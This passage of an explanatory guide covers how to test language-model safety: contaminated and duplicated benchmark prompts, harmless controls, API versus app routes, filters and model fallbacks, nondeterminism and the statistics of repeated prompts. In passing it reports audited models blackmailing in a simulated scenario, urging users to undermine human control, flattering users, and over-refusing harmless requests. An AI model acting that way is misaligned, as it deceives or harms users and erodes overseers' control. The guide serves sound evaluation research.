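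Even separate rates for each category don't show that a model is weaker in one category than in another. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody calibrates the difficulty of the requests, so the test on hate speech may be much harder than the one on adult content. Categories with the same name can also differ between test sets. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked models by category, the rankings from different benchmarks agreed well on fraud (an average correlation of 0.84) and poorly on political campaigning (0.37) and privacy (0.29). They matched categories by label and call this analysis exploratory, but the weak agreement on politics fits what Chouldechova and colleagues found in the ten political requests.

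### Public requests

Quick testers like public collections because they are free and familiar. Developers can download them too, and may train a model to refuse those exact requests, on purpose or by accident. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which introduced a widely used public test of refusals, warned of this and suggested keeping some requests private. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of training models to refuse in a psychologically informed way, 37 of SORRY-Bench's 440 basic requests ended up in the training data because the test and the training data drew on the same public sources. The trained model did well on requests similar to those it had seen, but it refused only 17% of the unsafe requests in another public test, compared with 59% before the training.

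Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a bigger gap in ten filters that sort requests into safe and unsafe. The best filter classified 91.0% of the public requests correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Another filter's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects contamination, but most of the new requests were disguised as business or research tasks, so they may have been harder. The study tested filters, not chat models, and it is still unclear how much contamination raises a new chat model's scores.

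The direction of the error is clearer, since leaked requests make a model look safer than it is. HarmBench had been public for almost a year when Cisco used it. Leakage can't explain R1's 100%, but it could partly explain o1's 26%, and outsiders have no way to check whether it does.

Public collections also contain many near-duplicates. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) counts a request as duplicated if at least one other request in the collection is nearly the same. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were duplicated, and at 0.99, over 11% were almost exact copies. HarmBench has far fewer duplicates. Even at a looser threshold of 0.85, 16% of its requests were duplicated, compared with 3.5% in a sample of school mathematics problems of the same size. Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold. They also object to the blunt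 wording of both collections, in which people say they want to commit a crime "without getting caught". Few real criminals would word a request that way, and such requests are easy to refuse.

Duplicates reduce the independent evidence and distort the mix of requests. If 20 requests out of 100 are versions of the same question about identity theft, reliably refusing that question lowers a model's overall compliance rate by up to 20 points. Drawing requests at random from the collection reproduces the distortion. Near-copies are easy to remove beforehand. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which presents a test set discussed below, compared requests on the same topic and dropped those that scored above 0.7 on Rouge-L, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1.

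MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, has the best-resourced answer to these problems. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how it bought new requests from three suppliers and divided 24,000 of them at random into a practice set for developers and a confidential set for official grades. Each set has 1,000 requests in each of 12 categories, enough to measure a rate of 5% within a category to about 1.4 percentage points either way. MLCommons also holds requests in reserve and rotates them into the official set. If a system does much worse on those, its developer has probably tuned it to the old ones. A firm cannot copy this in a day, but it can write twenty or thirty requests of its own and report the results separately from those on public requests. With so few requests, only a large gap between the two results would mean much.

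### Harmless look-alikes

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so it gets the best possible score on a test made up only of harmful requests. A broken connection that returns only error messages may get the same score. Testers therefore also need control requests, which look dangerous but deserve an answer.

Harmful and harmless requests test different things. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models on both and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. On one test set, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Tested on the harmful requests alone, it would have looked reasonably cautious. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever refused a harmless request, but it gave unsafe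 answers to 29.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures, so a model can do well on both. These are mostly small, older models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

Good controls resemble the harmful requests in everything except the harm. XSTest, a public set, has 250 safe requests that sound unsafe and 200 unsafe ones built on the same sentence patterns. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes a newer set of 580, with safe and unsafe requests for each of 12 types. *OpenSafeIntent* goes further, with benign, malicious and ambiguous versions of each task that share the same subject and level of detail. If a model answers the benign version and refuses the malicious one, it is responding to the user's purpose and not just to an alarming word.

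Chu and colleagues' list of harmful requests included two harmless political ones, so models lost marks for answering them even though answering was the right response. These two requests would have made decent controls.

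## Choosing the access route and settings

The tester has to decide where to send the requests. Most researchers choose the developer API because a script can send hundreds of requests unattended. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Researchers in 96% of those studies tested mainly through APIs. Most of the public uses the apps, where the same question may get a different answer.

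### What a request passes through

Besides the system prompt, a consumer app may add saved memories and earlier turns of the conversation to the user's message. A filter may check all this before a model answers. A router may choose which model replies and how long it reasons first, and that model may search the web. Another filter may then check the answer. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, list most of these layers for apps and APIs. The usual arrangement, with downloaded weights added, is:

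| Layer | Consumer app | Developer API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company's own, often hidden | The tester's, or none | The tester's, or none |
| Input and output filters | Usually | Often, but they may differ from the app's | None |
| Routing to another model | Often automatic | Usually only if the tester sets it up | None |
| Reasoning mode | The user or the router chooses | The tester chooses, within limits | The tester chooses |
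| Memory | Often on | None | None |
| Web search | Often automatic | Only on request | None |
| Account type, age and country | Can change limits and protections | Can affect access | Irrelevant |
| Numerical precision of the weights | The company decides | The host decides | The tester decides |

These layers affect one another. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filters on its Fable models check everything the model reads, including memory, search results and attached files. If memory is on, a tester's earlier questions about malware might therefore cause a later, harmless question to be blocked.

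Web search can change which route scores higher. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 203 questions from SafetyBench to GPT-5.3 Instant. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge and doesn't measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. Without search, the API got 88.5% right and the ChatGPT app 85.9%. With search, the API fell to 80.6% and the app only to 84.4%. A tester who left search at its default on each route could easily mistake the effect of search for a difference between the routes.

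A model's safeguards can also depend on which company hosts it, even if its weights are secret. When Anthropic changed its biology filter on 6 August 2026, it updated its own apps and API first, and the versions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms were to follow.

### SPLX's three versions of GPT-5

SPLX ran its attacks on the older GPT-4o as well as GPT-5, with the same three choices of system prompt. Its report gives these overall scores, where higher is better:

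| System prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 29 |
| Basic | 57 | 81 |
| Hardened by SPLX | 55 | 97 |

The basic prompt raised GPT-5's score by 46 points, two and a half times the gap between the two models when neither had a prompt. Anyone who compared GPT-5 with a basic prompt to GPT-4o without one would conclude that GPT-5 was much safer. GPT-4o always scored higher when both models were tested with the same prompt, so SPLX's ranking is more reliable than any of its individual scores.

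The test's design explains part of the low score without a system prompt. In the "business alignment" category, raw GPT-5 scored 1.74 and raw GPT-4o scored zero. Without a system prompt, a model has no information that it is working for a bank, so it can't be expected to turn away off-topic questions or avoid recommending a rival bank. SPLX also gives no hallucination score for raw GPT-5, so the score of 11 may cover fewer categories than the score of 57.

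The overall scores are hard to reconstruct. Compared with the basic prompt, the hardened prompt raised GPT-5's security score by 12 points and its business score by 24, left hallucination at 100, and lowered safety by 6, yet the overall score fell. If that score is a weighted average of the four categories, safety must make up at least two-thirds of it. SPLX says in its summary that its hardening brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels", although the model's safety score fell.

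None of the three versions was ChatGPT. UNU mistook the basic prompt for ChatGPT's standard protection, probably because SPLX's summary attributes that prompt to OpenAI. Even OpenAI's real system prompt would not have made the API equivalent to ChatGPT. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating system prompts for five chatbots to API requests, the average gap between API and app scores shrank only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, but changing the temperature and reasoning settings didn't reliably close the gap either.

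### Two configurations of Kimi K3

SPLX changed only the system prompt. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, changed several layers at once. The audit, for a group called Anzen Research, came out two weeks after the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model. Agarwal reached the model through Moonshot's own service and through Together, a company that hosts open models:

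| | Moonshot | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | On | Off |
| Provider's filter | On | None |
| Blackmail in a simulated scenario | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the grader |
| Honesty score, out of 1 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |

A tester with only the Moonshot results would describe the model as honest but refusing far too much, while one with only the Together results would describe it as dishonest but refusing about the right amount. Agarwal published both sets of results and argued that any single figure would mislead.

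The audit is less convincing about the causes. The host, the reasoning mode and the filter all changed at once, yet Agarwal attributes the differences in honesty and blackmail to reasoning. That may be right, but one more run on Together with reasoning switched on would have tested it. The explanation for the refusals is better supported, because Moonshot's filter returned empty answers to most of the harmless requests, which the model itself never refused.

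A filter can also make a test understate a model's knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.4% on 1,273 four-option questions about dangerous biology, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A filter had blocked 757 of the questions, and the model scored 65.1% on the rest.

Hosts sometimes store a model's weights at lower precision, with fewer digits, to save memory, which can change the model's answers. The audit can't show this effect. Together ran K3 in a compact format called MXFP4, but Moonshot had released the weights in that format, and Agarwal had no higher-precision run for comparison.

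Agarwal also lost the API key used for GPT-4o, one of the three comparison models, and for some of the grading. OpenAI revoked it, citing prohibited biological use. The logs contained no sign that this had affected the answers, but a tester working to a launch-week deadline could lose access partway through testing.

### Which model answered

Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8, which complicated the dispute over Pliny's screenshots, can also mislead a tester. After a switch, Anthropic's apps stay on Opus for the rest of the conversation. If the switch happens on the first of twenty messages and the tester misses the notice, they will attribute twenty Opus answers to Fable.

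The API switches models only if the customer has set this up. Otherwise, it returns a success code and the reason the model stopped. A script that checks only for error codes could record this as an empty answer, which a careless grader might then count as a model refusal.

Anthropic now falls back to Opus 5 for blocked biology requests, but still uses Opus 4.8 for blocked requests about offensive hacking. A tester who knows only that a fallback happened therefore can't tell which model replied.

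Mistaking Opus's answer for Fable's can distort the result in either direction. If Opus gives a harmful answer, Fable's filter may look broken even though it caught the request. If Opus gives a weak answer, the tester may conclude that Fable knows little. A harmful answer from Opus still counts against the product, because a user who chose Fable received it, but the fault is in a different part of the system.

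Logs may not show that a safeguard has weakened a model's answers. At launch, Fable 5 had safeguards that made its help with building advanced language models less effective, and users weren't told. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted a statement to Wired in which Anthropic apologized and promised to make these safeguards visible. While they were hidden, a tester could have mistaken deliberately weakened answers for the best the model could do.

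ChatGPT's router creates a similar problem, because the fast GPT-5 model did much worse than the reasoning model in OpenAI's tests with known jailbreaks. A result for "GPT-5" means little if nobody knows which of the two models replied. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, point out that outsiders cannot test the router at scale through the API.

### When the developer says it was the wrong product

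CCDH's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o led to a dispute over the access route. CCDH's chief executive said OpenAI had "promised users greater safety" but delivered an upgrade that generates more potential harm. According to Futurism, OpenAI replied that CCDH had used the API rather than the chatbot, which has more safeguards. OpenAI added that the study did not reflect changes made in early October, including an updated model, automatic routing to safer models, and parental controls.

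The objection about the access route is fair, because CCDH's claim was about users, and a test of the API can't show what ChatGPT's users saw. But OpenAI's reply, as reported, included no evidence that the app would have done better on the same 120 prompts.

The objection about dates is valid for descriptions of ChatGPT after the 3 October update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. An improvement that large also suggests that the earlier version had a real problem.

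*The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, an older Proof News article, describes an earlier dispute of this kind. AI companies had dismissed some of the outlet's previous findings because it tested through APIs. Proof News replied that this was the only way to test at scale, and that the companies were also selling the API as a product. The article also reports that when a reporter asked Claude whether climate change was a hoax, Claude answered through the API that there were reasonable arguments on several sides, but firmly rejected the idea in the app.

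Developers' usual assumption is that the app is safer. Studies that measured both routes give it only partial support:

- Kirgis and colleagues held 56 conversations of 20 turns each about conspiracies, delusions and similar subjects. GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API, with nearly twice the intensity of flattery, escalation and other bad behavior. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app. OpenAI's documentation presents both API models as stand-ins for the ones in the app.
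- Klem and Peters collected 57,000 responses from four chatbots and found that the apps were generally more sycophantic. DeepSeek reversed the pattern on one measure, siding with both parties to the same quarrel in 43% of cases in the app and 82.3% through the API.
- *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 22 points higher through the API, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 21 points higher on the web.
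- *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) found differences in answers to health questions, several of which changed direction when the underlying GPT model changed.

Only *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) looked mainly at how the two routes moderate sensitive requests. It sent 100 sensitive statements to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by both routes and concluded that the web apps were consistently more restrictive. With GPT-4o as the grader, ChatGPT's web app was more restrictive on 18 statements and its API on 13. If neither route were stricter, a split at least that uneven would occur almost half the time, and one at least as uneven as Gemini's 18 to 9 about one time in eight. Human graders found even smaller differences, three statements to one for ChatGPT and six to four for Gemini. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader, the gap for ChatGPT was enormous, but its grades matched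 the humans' on only 14% of those pairs. The app may well be stricter, but this study doesn't establish by how much.

Rankings also differ between the API and the apps. Wang and colleagues ran nine benchmarks on seven systems and found that API scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher than app scores. The correlation between API and app rankings averaged only 0.52. Most of these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so the figures can't be used to correct a jailbreak rate measured through the API, but they suggest that a close ranking from the API may not hold in the apps.

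### The case for each route

The API is much easier to test well than the app. The tester can fix the system prompt, send every request in the same form and rerun the whole test cheaply. Businesses also build products on the API, so a weakness there can spread to those products. Criminals can use scripts to send requests through the API too. If anyone with a payment card can get dangerous help that way, the app's extra filters offer little protection.

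The app is the right choice for claims about what teenagers, patients or the general public encounter, but testing it is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours. At that rate, the 520 AdvBench requests would take more than ten hours. Wang and colleagues also warn that companies' terms may restrict automated browsing. Lipphardt and colleagues had to enter their statements by hand because the sites blocked their software.

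Researchers have tried to imitate the app instead. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) combined OpenAI's separate moderation service with answers from its API models, because OpenAI offers no API that returns what ChatGPT users see. This approximation is reasonable but calls for caution, because system prompts did not close the gap in Wang and colleagues' study. *Challenges of Auditing* recommends that regulators require developers of consumer health AI to give researchers scalable access to the consumer versions.

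Testing downloaded weights shows what someone can do after removing every filter. For an open model, this is the relevant test for claims about determined attackers, since the developer can't take the weights back. It provides little evidence about people who use the developer's own app.

A team with only a few days could run its full set of requests through the API, then enter 30 of them by hand in the app on the same day. Thirty pairs are too few to measure a small difference, but they would reveal a large one, such as one caused by a filter that blocks nearly everything.

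### Updates after launch

The system can change while the product's name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with results from mid-August for the same 14 opening prompts. In August, the model showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good. By October, the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, so a difference in the testing method is a less likely explanation. OpenAI's 3 October update may be the cause, although OpenAI described it as a change to ChatGPT's default model and did not publish the addendum about it until 27 October.

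That test used the API model "gpt-5-chat-latest", and a name ending in "latest" can point to a new model at any time. Some developers also offer dated names, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", which are meant to keep pointing to the same model. The filters around a model can still change even if the model doesn't. When Fable 5 returned in July after its brief withdrawal, Anthropic had added a classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests, so a June test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would have been out of date.

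Developers' own comparisons have the same problem. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 system card that its scores for older models still in use come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch. If an older model's score differs between two documents, the model may have changed.

Testers can detect a large change in a hosted model by repeating a small, fixed set of requests at the start and end of the test, and again just before publication. Downloaded weights don't need this check because a saved copy stays the same.

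### What to record

CCDH did this well in another test, of how OpenAI handles reports of harmful content. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* states that the account belonged to a fictional 13-year-old in Dublin, that a VPN placed it in Ireland, that all settings but one were at their defaults, and that testing took place on 16 September 2025. For a safety test of a new model, the record should include:

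- the access route, the host and, for open models, the version and precision of the weights
- the exact model name requested, the name returned with each answer, and any notice of a switch
- the full system prompt, or a statement that there was none
- any filter settings, with blocks, errors and empty answers kept separate from refusals
- the reasoning mode, temperature and maximum length, or a statement that they were at their defaults
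- whether memory, web search, attached files and custom instructions were on, and whether each request began a new conversation
- the account's plan, stated age and country, and any special access or restrictions
- the date and time of every request, including the time zone

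## Asking the same question more than once

A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so the result of a test that sends each prompt once depends partly on luck. Repeating the prompts reduces the effect of luck, but it takes time and money that the tester could have spent on new prompts, and it often improves the estimate much less than the number of answers suggests.

### Why the answers differ

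Above temperature zero, answers to the same prompt vary mainly because the software chooses tokens at random. One unlikely word early in an answer can lead the model to begin giving harmful instructions instead of refusing. Answers often vary at temperature zero too, even though the software always takes the most likely token, which should produce the same answer every time.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the same question can get different answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can determine which one the software picks. The answer a tester gets can therefore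 depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

The lab sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in eight. When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. But the rewritten software took 42 seconds, with a smaller model, for a job that normally took 26, so companies that host models have a reason not to use it.

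Some APIs let the tester set a seed, a number that makes the random choices repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only those choices and does not affect the rounding.

Rounding matters most when the model's top choices for the next token are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that its effect was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model should therefore keep refusing a request that it almost always refuses, but it may refuse a borderline request on one run and answer it on another. The effect on a whole test also depends on the number of questions. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran small models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. One reasoning model's score had a standard deviation of 9 percentage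 points on a mathematics contest with 30 questions, but only 1 point on a set of 500.

### How often the verdict changes

In *The Instability of Safety*, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, Larsen (2026) measured how much repeating a question matters for refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, without jailbreaks, to four open models. Each model answered every prompt at four temperatures, with five seeds at each temperature, which produced 70,080 answers in total. A language model then graded each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help.

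Larsen says a prompt "flips" if its answers don't all get the same grade. With five answers per prompt, an average of 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how often a single answer matched the majority verdict on the same prompt. When the majority came from all 20 answers, it matched 92.5% of the time. At a single temperature, where the majority came from five answers, the results were:

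| Temperature | Prompts that flipped, average of four models | One Llama answer matched the majority | The verdict of three Llama answers matched the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 19.4% | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Many of the flips were between a refusal and partial help. Over all 20 answers, 24.9% of prompts flipped on average, but only 11.4% did if partial help counted as a refusal, and 17.8% if it counted as full help. Copyright requests were especially unstable. Larsen classed 89% of them as unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm, although these categories came from a keyword search. The grader also caused some flips. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts at temperature zero, but the grader still gave mixed grades on nine of those prompts.

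A test with one answer per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the one-shot rate, the chance that a single answer is a failure. Some prompts that usually get refusals will get a harmful answer, and some that usually get harmful answers will get a refusal, but these errors cancel out on average. The 92.5% therefore doesn't mean that such a test gets the failure rate wrong by 7.5 points.

Scoring each prompt by the majority of several answers can distort the measured rate of harmful answers. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 30% of the time, whichever prompt it gets. A test with one answer per prompt would measure a rate of about 30%, but taking the majority would lower it to about 22% with three answers per prompt and 10% with nine. The majority shows what a model usually does with a prompt rather than how often it fails.

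### Evidence from the leading models

Larsen's models had 7 to 12 billion parameters (weights), far fewer than the leading models. The 2026 evidence on leading models is indirect and mixed.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) tested models on a choice between a certain payoff and a gamble, with 50 repeats for each of eleven payoffs. At temperature 1, the point at which GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 switched from the gamble to the certain payoff hardly varied. For Claude Opus 5, it varied about nine times as much as for the next least stable model. The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable, but the figures it reports are standard deviations, so a higher number means less stability. Across five generations of OpenAI models, newer ones generally varied less.

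*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found much less consistency in agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It tested each model five times on each of 110 ordinary office requests with a hidden risk. In one, the agent has to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance without revealing the reason on the company calendar. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, with no violation in any of the five attempts on 72.7% of tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro managed this on only 9.1% of tasks but was safe at least once on 51.8%, so on 43% of tasks whether it looked safe depended on the attempt. Gemini 3.8 Flash was safe every time on more tasks than DeepSeek (23.6%) but safe at least once on fewer (46.4%), so which of the two ranks as safer depends on the measure used.

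These figures probably overstate how unstable an ordinary safety test would be. Li and colleagues chose tasks that another leading model had usually failed, and their grader agreed with the majority of human reviewers only 90% of the time, so some of the mixed results may be grading errors. More importantly, neither study used harmful requests. Current models may well be more consistent than Larsen's when someone asks for a bomb recipe, but a tester can easily check this by repeating some of the prompts.

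### Five failures in fifty prompts

Suppose a tester sends 50 prompts once each and gets five harmful answers. The best estimate of the failure rate is 10%, but another 50 prompts from the same population might have produced two failures or nine. A 95% confidence interval shows how much this matters. It comes from a method that, over many repeated tests, would produce a range containing the true rate about 95% of the time. For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

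$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured failure rate, $n$ is the number of prompts, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.1$ and $n = 50$, the interval runs from 4.3% to 21.4%, so the model might fail on anywhere from about one in 23 requests to one in five.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a simpler formula, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works well for large tests, but for this one it gives 1.7% to 18.3%. With zero failures, it gives a range of zero width, which wrongly implies that the model never fails, whereas the rule of three gives a sensible upper limit.

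Both intervals account only for chance in which prompts the tester drew and which answers the model gave. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also included the effects of choices such as which model grades the answers and how its prompt is worded. In studies of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large.

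### More prompts or more answers per prompt

Suppose the tester sends each of the 50 prompts ten times and gets 50 harmful answers out of 500. Ten answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence, so setting $n = 500$ in the Wilson formula gives an interval that is too narrow, 7.7% to 12.9%. If the tester happened to choose prompts that the model handles badly, sending them again won't reveal it.

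Miller separates the variation between prompts from the variation within a prompt. Let $p_i$ be the chance that an answer to prompt $i$ is harmful. With $K$ answers to each of $n$ prompts, the variance of the measured rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from differences between prompts and the second from the randomness of individual answers. Increasing $K$ shrinks only the second term.

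The within-prompt correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. If every prompt always gets the same verdict, $\rho$ is 1 and repeats add nothing. If all prompts have the same failure rate, $\rho$ is 0 and a repeat is as good as a new prompt. Statisticians use $\rho$ to calculate the design effect, the factor by which the variance exceeds that of the same number of independent answers. For ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.6, it is

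$$1 + (K-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.6 = 6.4$$

Dividing 500 by 6.4 gives 78, so the 500 answers carry about as much information as 78 independent ones. The interval becomes 5.1% to 18.6%, only a little narrower than the one from the original 50 answers. Other ways of spending the effort, with the same correlation, compare as follows:

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Equivalent number of independent answers |
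|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 68 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 78 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 83 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

The correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration. In one of Miller's examples, where the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is one third. The correlation is probably higher in most refusal tests, since about three-quarters of Larsen's prompts got the same grade in all 20 answers.

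For a fixed number of answers, new prompts are always at least as good as repeats for estimating a rate over a population. Repeats make sense when new prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ and each answer costs $c_a$, the most efficient number of answers per prompt is

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_a}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If an expert needs ten minutes to write and check a prompt, each answer takes ten seconds to collect and grade, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6, the best number of times to ask each prompt, $K$, is about six. A tester who takes prompts from a large free collection should ask each one once.

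Testers also need repeats when they care about particular prompts. To learn how a chatbot responds to one specific message about suicide, they have to send that message many times. Repeats are also needed to find rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), taking 10,000 answers per prompt increased the number of prompts with at least one harmful answer by a factor of 6 to 60. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that models with similar scores on a few answers per prompt could have different failure rates when he took more. He also warns that the same temporary server condition may affect repeated answers, which makes the calculated uncertainty too small.

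A tester can get the interval approximately right without knowing the correlation, by averaging the answers to each prompt and calculating the standard error from those 50 averages. If groups of prompts share a template, the tester should average over each group instead. Miller found that a correction of this kind tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. A free Python library, *evalci* (2026), does these calculations.

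The right unit of analysis for repeated answers depends on the claim. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 biology prompts to 19 models five times each and found that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The interval around that estimate was 15 to 30 when the researchers grouped the answers by prompt, and 6 to 78 when they grouped them by model. The narrower interval describes how these same models would respond to other prompts, while the wider one also allows for differences between models. Because the study included only four Anthropic models, it provides much less evidence about the next model Anthropic releases.

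### Comparing two models on the same prompts

In CCDH's comparison, GPT-5 gave 63 harmful responses to 120 prompts and GPT-4o gave 52. If CCDH had used separate prompts for each model, two equally safe models would differ by at least that much roughly 15% of the time. But it used the same prompts for both, so comparing the two models' responses prompt by prompt would be a more sensitive test than comparing totals.

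McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the two models' verdicts differed, because prompts on which both failed or both succeeded don't help determine which is safer. If the models are equally safe, each should do worse on about half of these prompts, like heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. GPT-5's eleven extra harmful responses could have come from eleven prompts on which only GPT-5 failed and none on which only GPT-4o did, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The split could also have been 30 to 19, which would happen about 15% of the time. The result is significant at the usual 5% level if the verdicts differed on 25 prompts or fewer. The two totals don't show whether they did, so a tester should publish how many prompts only the first model failed and how many only the second failed.

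A few differing verdicts can be enough to tell two models apart if most of them point the same way. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on 100 disguised harmful prompts. The verdicts differed on only seven prompts, but the same model refused all seven. If the models were equally likely to refuse, the probability of this would be 1.6%.

Repeated answers help much more in a paired comparison, where two models are compared question by question, than in estimating a single rate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 programming questions. Two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points for a statistically significant result if the tester compares their overall scores, and by 8 points in a paired comparison. With pairing and many answers per question, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.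 Pairing removes much of the variation between questions, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Averaging repeated answers then reduces the randomness within each question. Wang studied mathematics and programming, and the gain may be smaller for refusals if developers differ on which requests their models should refuse.

Testers can also compare a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this as a null test, since the true difference between two runs of the same model is zero. If two runs of the same model differ as much as the two models being compared, the tester has no evidence that one model is safer.

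### Are three answers per prompt enough?

Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt in the conclusion, but elsewhere in the revised paper recommends one at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The adjusted advice is sensible for deciding what a model usually does with each prompt. At temperature 1, even three answers gave a different verdict from the majority of five on about one prompt in twenty, although the three were among the five, which made agreement more likely.

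*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) has the same problem. For models with their safeguards intact, a safety score from one run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, while an average of nine runs differed by only 0.9 points. The second difference is small partly because the two averages share nine runs. If the runs are independent, an average of nine would typically be about 3 points from the long-run average, and an average of three about 5 points.

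Asking each prompt three times is usually a poor way to estimate a rate. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6, asking 150 prompts once gives more than twice as much information as asking 50 prompts three times. Three answers are also too few to find uncommon failures reliably. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 10% of the time, all three answers will be harmless 73% of the time.

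A better plan for a quick test is to ask every prompt once and then ask 20 of them, chosen at random, four more times. That adds 80 answers and gives a rough idea of how often the verdict changes.

Setting the temperature to zero, as Cisco did for R1, is a poor substitute for repeats. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the behavior the tester is trying to measure. In an extreme case, a model that gives harmful answers 30% of the time at its normal temperature might never give one at zero. The average may change less. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But at higher temperatures, more prompts had a small chance of success instead of practically none. Testers should use the product's default temperature unless they have a reason to study another.

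### When one answer is enough

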